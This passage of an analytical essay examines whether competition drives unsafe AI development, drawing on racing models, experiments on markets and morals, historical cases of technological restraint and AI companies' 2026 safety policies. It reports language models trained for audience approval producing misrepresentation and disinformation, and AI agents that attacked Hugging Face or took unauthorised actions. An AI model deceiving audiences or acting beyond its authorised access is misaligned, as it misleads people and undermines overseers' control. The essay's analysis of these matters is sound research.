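A similar curve appears in part of *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh calculate the lowest and highest levels that technology can reach before both firms stop. In one example, both limits are about 1.0 when profits don't depend on who is ahead. They are about 1.9 and 3.5 when being ahead matters moderately, and about 1.6 and 4.7 when it matters twice as much. As rivalry intensifies, the lower limit rises and then falls, while the upper limit keeps rising.

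More competition therefore doesn't always speed up development, but it probably does among frontier developers while they are close together, because the incentive to get ahead is then strongest. If one company pulled well ahead, its rivals might become discouraged. *Racing to the Precipice* also implies that the leader could then take more safety precautions without losing the race, though nothing would oblige it to use its lead that way once its rivals were no longer a threat.

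Faster AI development isn't always more dangerous. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AI arrive sooner, but it also makes AI safer if there are few enough firms. In that case, a limit on computing power could backfire by leaving firms less to spend on safety.

### Which assumptions trap a company

In Gan's model, three labs race because the first to arrive is more likely to win the market and because each lab considers only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. It would fall to 12 percent if arriving early brought no market advantage, and to 33 percent if that advantage remained but each lab took full account of the danger from its own research. A common rule that removed both reasons for racing would lower it to 6 percent.

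These figures come from an invented scenario. Gan also chose the reward for arriving early so that the labs would put half their computing power into research, which means the model isn't independent evidence that the reward is that large. When the assumed danger is smaller, the reward explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule. Still, both reasons matter in every version, which suggests that safety rules alone won't slow a race. In Gan's calculations, making each lab spend five times as much of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs also race harder.

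The company-level claim is most convincing when a small lead is worth a lot and rivals will carry on whatever the company does. It also requires that the company think the danger is small or expect others to bear most of it. A company with a long lead, or one whose customers pay for safety, can still compete while being careful. If rivals can see each other slow down and all take the danger seriously, they may be able to slow down together without government involvement. The same reasoning applies to states, so the system-level claim also depends on what governments believe about the danger and how well they can observe each other.

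None of these models can test the autonomy claim, because the competitors' goals are assumptions of the model. The competitors may end up in a race that none of them wanted, but the race has no purpose beyond theirs, and it changes when their payoffs or beliefs change.

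## Experiments and field studies on what competition does to conduct

In the formal models, a competitor cuts corners whenever it gains by doing so. Real people may hold back out of conscience, or take risks that aren't worth taking. Economists have used experiments and the records of real businesses to try to measure how much competition changes people's behavior, and computer scientists have begun to run similar tests on language models. The effects vary a lot, and competition sometimes improves behavior.

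### The price of a mouse

In May 2012, 787 people in Bonn took part in an experiment in which they could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have been killed, so anyone who turned down the money saved one. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, had some participants choose alone between €10 and the mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 124 people who chose alone, 46 percent took the money. Of the 36 sellers in the pairs, 72 percent were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a market with more traders, the price of a mouse's life fell much further. The setting made little difference when the choice raised no moral question.

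Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) replied that their individual and market labels were the wrong way round, because a typical market involves a shopper who sees a fixed price and decides alone, not two people haggling over a known sum. It also noted that about the same share of mice died in both settings, 45.9 percent and 47.7 percent. Falk and Szech answered that if 46 percent of people will trade at €10, both members of a random pair will be willing only about 21 percent of the time, so bargaining more than doubled the deaths. But a pair can also split the money unevenly. Someone who would accept €5 can trade with someone who insists on €15, so the predicted share of deaths should be higher than 21 percent, and the effect of bargaining is smaller than Falk and Szech thought.

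A more damaging objection is that the people who chose alone did so only once, while the pairs bargained ten times, and a seller counted as willing after accepting €10 or less in any round. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. About 400 people in Zurich could either take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows how many were willing, at least once, to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

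| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **No market** | 41% | 69% |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 42% | 75% |

The original gap reappears between the top left and the bottom right, but within each column the market makes no significant difference. Ten rounds give people ten chances to lapse, which explains some but not all of the increase from left to right. In both ten-round settings, 57 percent were willing when judged by their typical round instead of their worst. Many participants held out in one round and gave way in another, as if good behaviour had earned them an exception. Standards didn't decline steadily over the ten rounds. An AI developer that decides about safety at every release also gets many chances to make an exception, even without rivals.

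These experiments are a weak test of the excuse that matters most for AI companies, that somebody else will build the system anyway. Falk and Szech call this excuse "replacement logic" in their reply to Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, note that earlier experiments let each trader exchange at most one unit, so a trader who objected could prevent a sale. When traders can trade many units, the least moral trader determines how much is sold. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested the excuse directly, and their results suggest that it has less influence where people share a clear norm against the conduct. So a norm about what responsible developers do might restrain a company even when its refusal wouldn't stop the technology.

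### One question, 45 experiments

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) studied how much the results of such tests depend on their design. They invited teams around the world to design an online experiment on the same question, then ran 45 of the 95 designs they received, with about 400 people in each and 18,123 in total. In one design, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, they also got £0.70 for reporting more than a rival, so lying helped them win. In another design, the best of 25 players at a computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

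On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, someone who had competed would behave worse than someone who hadn't about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition made no difference. The true effect may be smaller. In four designs, different numbers of people dropped out of the competitive and non-competitive versions, and without those designs the average falls to 0.066. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

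The differences between designs were much larger than the average effect. Because of these differences and chance, a single experiment could have found anything from a fairly large harm (−0.477) to a moderate benefit (0.308). If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimate, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. They found that three features of the designs together explained only about 6 percent of the variation: the kind of moral behaviour measured, whether winning brought money, and whether behaving badly helped people win. *Morals and Markets* used a single design, so it could not have settled the general question even without the problem of repetition.

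One of the 45 teams found a possible reason for the small average. After its number-guessing contest, the losers became more dishonest by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners behaved as before. The team hadn't planned this analysis, and The Conversation (2023) describes the result as not yet replicated.

A small average effect doesn't refute the claim about companies, because the volunteers were playing for a few pounds and none risked their livelihood by staying honest.

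### Two volunteers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each volunteer ran a company that raced against one other company. A safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner could lose all their earnings, and the risk of this grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

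| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64% |
| **60%** | 105 | 56% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60. They also expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The rules gave even the reckless-looking players in the last group a reason to take some risk. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who is always unsafe can expect about 12 units, far less than the 59 that two safe players get each. But in a nine-round race, a single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of losing it, for an expected payoff of about 99 units. The best strategy is to be slightly less safe than the rival, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

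Players also seemed to respond to each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance.

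The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. But among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to play unsafe again. The result from the number-guessing contest makes it more plausible that falling behind matters, but neither study included a planned test of this.

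Every volunteer had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition added to their risk-taking. It shows that people will often take a risk under rules that reward it. But the volunteers couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or share the prize, so their choices aren't evidence that they would have raced if they could have changed the rules.

### Language models trained to win an audience

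El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether AI models behave worse when trained to compete. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 different people and chose between pairs of texts. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning texts and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons for its choices. GPT-4o checked the results for misconduct.

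The table shows results for the version that included the audience's reasons. The gain is how many percentage points above 50 the trained model scored against the same model before training.

| Task | Model | Gain | Kind of misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales** | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
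| **Elections** | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections** | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media** | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

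The study's best-known figures make the link between higher sales and more deception look more consistent than it was. Its summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different ways of training Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7 percent rise in deception. Percentage rises can also mislead when the starting point is low. Across the 1,024 products El and Zou tested, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be noise. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be noise.

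El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Misleading pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, by 18 and 19 percent on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, so the gain in sales wasn't just a quirk of the simulated customers. But these people couldn't try the product, return it or warn other buyers, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims.

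The experiment also has no version without competition. A monopolist could train a model on what its customers like to hear and might get the same exaggerations. El and Zou measured the effect of training for an audience's approval, which competition encourages but doesn't require. Their results may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and get much more safety training.

OpenAI had already restricted some such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the job because of its election content. They found no comparable barrier to training for sales or social media. OpenAI could evidently turn down some of this business, though probably little of its revenue depended on it.

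### What customers want from a test and from a hospital

Records of real businesses avoid the problem of small stakes. American states require drivers to have their cars' exhaust tested, and most leave the testing to private firms paid by the drivers they inspect. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes aren't customers. Bennett et al. (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competitors weren't distributed at random, so other features of the areas where they cluster may explain part of the difference. But the lost customers show why an honest inspector would feel pressure to be lenient.

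In English hospitals, competition had the opposite effect. In 2006 the National Health Service began paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment and offering every patient a choice of five hospitals. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared how results changed in places with more and less competition. Suppose the death rate falls from 8 to 6 percent where hospitals have many rivals, and from 8 to 7 percent where they have few. A fall of one percentage point would probably have happened anyway, so the researchers would attribute only the other point to competition. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, the study found that monopoly power "substantially increases a patient's risk of death". *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) likewise found that deaths from heart attacks fell for patients in more competitive areas.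 Both studies concern the same reform, so they don't show that it would work elsewhere.

English hospitals and test stations both had to attract customers by means other than price, so price competition doesn't explain the difference between them. The hospitals couldn't undercut each other, and *Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that firms are especially likely to offer illegal favours when they can't compete on price. Hospitals competed to keep patients alive because patients want to survive, while test stations competed to hand out the certificates that drivers wanted. AI companies can be in either position, depending on whether the danger falls on their customers or on other people.

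*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms under more competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Buyers rarely know a firm's injury record, so customers' wishes may not be the whole explanation. The finding is a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that competition always makes firms cut back on whatever customers don't pay for.

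The test stations and hospitals had little control over the rules they competed under, which governments could change. England's government set the fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital. Some American states test cars at their own facilities, which don't need to please drivers to stay open.

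## Profitable technologies that were slowed, redirected or given up

Governments, scientists and protesters have sometimes kept a profitable technology off the market. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that people appear to have held back over safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

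### Choosing the cases

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has since collected such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It covers situations in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The researchers found examples by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then picked the promising ones, so the collection can't show how common restraint is. The known cases may also understate it, because people forget the weapons that armies planned but never built, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

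The group has investigated three cases in detail: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but a company that paid for it would collect hardly any of that. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to question the cases is doubt about who could capture the value. This doubt especially matters for the claim about companies, because no company is under pressure to provide a benefit that nobody can sell. A better test would involve a company that could have profited from a technology and a rival ready to profit in its place.

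### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One gave bacteria new resistance to drugs, and the other put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Some scientists feared that a modified gut bacterium could spread cancer. In February 1975, some 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety protocols (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year. Institutions had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and private companies complied voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

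Commercial pressure soon tested the rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a race between three groups to clone the insulin gene. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that observers expected the winner to gain drug contracts and probably a Nobel Prize. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory kept working with the resulting material after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed it. The university investigated only after rumours had spread.

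One of the competitors, Genentech, found a legal way round the guidelines. The strictest rules covered natural genes from higher organisms, which might carry unknown viruses, so Genentech hired chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. It won the race in 1978. The synthetic gene also avoided the danger that had prompted the rules. Nick Land could call this capital finding a route past an obstacle, but the rules had still redirected the research toward a method that avoided that danger.

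The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. Yi attributes this partly to commercial and political pressure and partly to new findings that made the experiments look safer. Imperiale and Casadevall think the original fears were greatly overstated. If they are right, relaxing the rules was sensible, and the moratorium had allowed time to find that out.

### Cloned and edited babies

Biologists took similar steps after the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012. *Trust in Science* recounts that they talked informally, published a call for a ban on some uses and then held a conference. Their main worry was editing embryos, because the children would pass any mistake on to their descendants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. According to the survey *Human Germline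 and Heritable Genome Editing*, 75 of 96 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permits it.

The American restriction is a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress attaches to its spending bills every year. It stops the drug regulator from considering trials of embryo editing. A supplier can restrain its customers as well. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) also reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses newer forms of CRISPR, forbids its licensees to edit embryos for pregnancies.

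Companies have given up little profit so far by not editing human embryos. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos, and a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders found that fewer than a dozen US births a year would need editing instead. Parents who want cleverer children would be a bigger market, but experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence. Two start-ups that planned to edit babies have closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. A founder of one has started another company, and Stein (2026) reports on its attempt to show that the benefits outweigh the risks in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

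The law explains less of the restraint in human cloning. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, observes that scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years and many countries had never banned cloned babies, yet nobody had announced an effort to make one. Conscience and a shortage of customers may each explain some of this. When a procedure does have customers, clinics can offer it in countries that don't ban it. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that an IVF technique using DNA from three people is illegal in the United States, but that clinics in countries without rules now offer it routinely.

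### Nuclear power after the 1970s

Some countries gave up nuclear power despite plenty of demand for it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that they lost $1–10 billion in value and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, with the deaths caused by coal smoke. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The United States never banned new reactors, but AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made them ten times as expensive to build.

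Restrictions on building reactors also kept the technology from improving. If each doubling of the number of reactors cuts the cost of the next one by 20 percent, a reactor that first costs $1 billion would cost $512 million after three doublings. If opposition stops the industry after one doubling, it would cost $800 million. The higher price can then discourage the orders that would have lowered it, reversing the positive feedback that Land describes. Limits on selling AI might slow its development in the same way, though a developer can keep improving a model that only its own staff use.

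American utilities cancelled reactors partly because of opposition, but also because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Italy could do without reactors partly because it could import electricity from France, which had built dozens. Some of the restraint is now weakening as demand returns. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a reactor that the owner would reopen at Three Mile Island, the site of America's best-known nuclear accident.

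### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, while protesters tore up trial fields and supermarkets dropped modified ingredients. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006. By then the European Union had resumed approvals, but farmers there still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have. Monsanto, the largest seller of modified seed, had already withdrawn most of its applications for EU approval.

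This is good evidence against the system-level claim. The rules burdened powerful companies, yet they lasted a quarter of a century despite foreign competition and a trade ruling. But subsidies and tariffs protect European farmers, so they could forgo a cheaper method more easily than most businesses could. Europeans also kept feeding their livestock imported modified soya. A society that can hold back a technology may still choose the wrong one to hold back. Many scientists think Europe's caution was excessive, and in December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

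### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years. It also cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, because they would cost more and customers had no reason to pay extra. In 1986 DuPont supported international limits, which would bind its foreign rivals and create a market for the substitutes. Simpson, the Victorian box maker who was ready to sign a petition for a law, had reasoned similarly.

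Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country in the United Nations has since joined. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, so a country could no longer profit by supplying everyone else. Richer members later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air, and emissions soon fell.

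The agreement was easier to reach than most because at least the largest economy, the United States, stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that US officials expected cuts to cost the country $21 billion over the long run and to bring benefits of more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The American government was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, though DuPont may have been. DuPont could also afford to give way, since its CFC sales of about $600 million a year were roughly 2 percent of its revenue.

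### Noble on the choice between two machines

Companies can also choose between two ways of developing the same technology. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied how factories automated metal cutting after the Second World War. With "record-playback", a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated to make copies. With numerical control, an engineer wrote the instructions in an office. Record-playback worked, but General Electric did little with it after developing it, and numerical control became the standard. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because they expected it to take decisions away from skilled, unionised machinists.

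In Noble's account, managers' preferences could have influenced which method was adopted, and the outcome might have been different if machinists had had a say. If competition alone had determined the outcome, the cheaper method would have won regardless of what managers thought of their machinists.

But cost may still explain the choice of numerical control. Aircraft makers needed curved parts that were hard to cut accurately by hand, and an engineer could correct a programme without making the part again. Control over workers can also save money if machinists have been using their skill to limit output. Noble replied that the US Air Force had paid for much of the development and bought many of the early machines, and that small workshops found them too expensive. This makes it less likely that numerical control won by being cheaper. But the Air Force's spending also weakened competition,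 so Noble's case shows that more than one path was technically possible. It doesn't show that a company facing strong competition could have taken the more expensive one.

### Polanyi's double movement

Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, expected societies to interfere with markets. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he described a "double movement" that began when nineteenth-century governments deliberately extended markets to land, labour and money, which nobody had produced for sale. People whose livelihoods and surroundings suffered then pushed back and won factory laws, public health rules and tariffs. Because countries with very different governments, including Victorian Britain and Bismarck's Germany, passed similar protections within a few decades, Polanyi concluded that the resistance was spontaneous, whereas free markets had needed planning.

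Marx had also described the fight over the Factory Acts, but Polanyi saw such resistance as being as much a part of market society as competition. On this view, Land describes the competition but not the resistance, which looks like the negative feedback that Jedlička expects to slow AI.

Protests against nuclear power and genetically modified crops fit Polanyi's double movement well, but Asilomar does not, because the scientists there acted before anybody had been hurt. The double movement also doesn't guarantee a good or timely result. Polanyi thought fascism grew out of the same conflict, and people usually push back after they have felt the harm. A response at that point can still correct long working hours, but it may come too late for an AI system that nobody can shut down.

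### Where restraint failed

Restraint has a worse record with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no way to check whether its members complied. *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) describes a secret meeting near Moscow in 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union renounced such weapons, at which scientists and officers discussed a plan to kill millions of Americans with them. The treaty may still have helped establish a norm. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon since then.

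After 1945 the great powers seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race. The American plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Any plan to pace AI while the democracies stay ahead would face this problem. Yet Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, including some that governments only considered, and most ended without a bomb. Military value therefore doesn't rule out restraint. But pressure and protection from the superpowers explain some of these cases, so it may take a powerful state to secure restraint.

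Software has been harder to contain than bombs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the United States treated encryption as a military export until 1996. By then PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released for free in 1991, had spread around the world.

### What the successes had in common, and what AI shares

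| Case | Profit forgone | Competitors | Could outsiders see a breach? | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | Small, mostly through delay | Three main groups in the insulin race | Sometimes, through rumours | Strictest rules a few years; some protocols still apply |
| **Edited babies** | Small so far | A few start-ups | Rarely | Yes, with one famous breach |
| **Nuclear power** | Billions of dollars a year | Many utilities, few reactor makers | Yes | For decades in some countries |
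| **Modified crops in Europe** | Uncertain, but most of a continent's seed market | A handful of seed companies | Yes, by testing plants | Mostly, since 1998 |
| **CFCs** | About $600 million a year in sales at DuPont | A few large producers, more later | Yes, by sampling the air | Yes, since 1987 |

All those who held back could manage without the technology. DuPont had products other than CFCs, Italy had sources of electricity other than nuclear power, and most couples could screen their embryos instead of editing them. Frontier AI developers differ greatly in how much they depend on AI. Google could rely on advertising revenue if it slowed down, but Anthropic and OpenAI have little else to sell. If training new models were limited, they could still sell existing ones, but their investors put in money expecting much more than that.

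In most of the successes, somebody also controlled something developers needed, such as research grants, permission to plant or access to foreign buyers. AI meets this condition in 2026. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors could find these centres about as easily as they could find a reactor, though it is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing.

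AI is more general than any technology in the table except perhaps recombinant DNA, so a broad ban would hurt almost every industry. The biologists dealt with this by restricting only particular experiments. Barnett similarly proposes banning training above a set amount of computing power while letting people keep using existing models. But Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, and AI has had many.

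A more serious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. A model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Rival states could never be sure that a government had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Acting before a model is trained therefore matters much more than acting early did with CFCs, where closing a factory stopped it from adding to the problem.

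Training may not stay easy to detect for long. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 30,000 chips today, it would take about 370 in four years at the lower rate, or about 8 in two years at the higher rate. Governments would then have to restrict research as well as chips, and limits on research are harder to check.

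Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. The biologists agreed on a moratorium within months, but they did not have to worry about military competition. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a pact between two leading AI powers, finds that both can gain from slowing down, provided each still has time to respond if the other secretly races ahead. The faster AI improves, the sooner inspectors must detect a violation.

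## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In 2026 the leading AI companies had no pact and no common inspectors, so each had to decide how careful to be without knowing what the others would do. They often discussed this problem, but their safety policies are better evidence of how they responded to it than their statements are. The sacrifices they made are stronger evidence than the policies, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

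### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. According to the Financial Times, testers sometimes got days, compared with months in the past. OpenAI had automated part of its testing, which can make a shorter test as good as a longer one. Automation is a weaker explanation for why outside testers also got less time.

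In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

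The condition about overall risk is easy to meet once a rival has released a dangerous model. If that model already helps people plan attacks, a second model that gives the same help adds little risk, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards and truthfully report that the overall risk had hardly changed. If every developer had such a clause, a single careless release could lower the standard for all of them. A company with safeguards rated 8 out of 10 might drop to 5 after a rival released a model rated 4. Others could follow, and each could still say that it was more careful than that rival. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism at the time. The clause is evidence of what OpenAI expected competition to do, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ever lowered a safeguard because of competition.

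Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. In the old wording, quoted by PC Gamer, its Responsible Scaling Policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such cases. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that requirement. Semafor describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

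Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports with outside review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that the company still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The previous version had a clause like OpenAI's, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. The new condition resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which uses its lead to take safety precautions and cannot take them without a lead.

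Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. No other frontier developer has endorsed the company-level claim so directly to explain its own decision. But Anthropic had just dropped a promise, so it had an interest in showing that it had no choice. Because it withdrew the promise, nobody can know what would have happened to a company that kept it.

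### The employees' statement and the summer pauses

The 1,171 employees who cited "intense competitive pressure" in *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Some of the people with the most influence over the pace of AI were therefore saying they could not control it alone. They asked for the tools to slow development but did not ask for a slowdown.

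In a personal comment accompanying the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", though an actor that is unwilling to stop may still be able to. In another, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their training. OpenAI acted after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, on the newest models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New monitoring adds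 about 20 percent to the computing needed for whatever it covers, so a company that monitored half of its computing would need about 10 percent more in total to do the same work.

In a newsletter the same week, OpenAI said that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. The newsletter also celebrated a "flywheel" in which better models attract users, whose money pays for the computing power to build better models still. This closely matches the feedback loop Land described. OpenAI's research evidently stayed busy in August despite the pause in one kind of training. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in the middle of that month than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026), though some of these may have been safety tests and the company was using more AI agents anyway.

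When OpenAI announced its pause that summer, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that, after its own models took unauthorised actions, it had paused training on unreleased models for several weeks. Perhaps it did not count a pause in some training as slowing down. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In doing so, it gave up work those engineers could have done on products to sell.

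Neither pause shows what happens to a company that stops alone, because both followed emergencies and the two companies most likely to take each other's customers slowed down in the same summer.

### Models held back from customers

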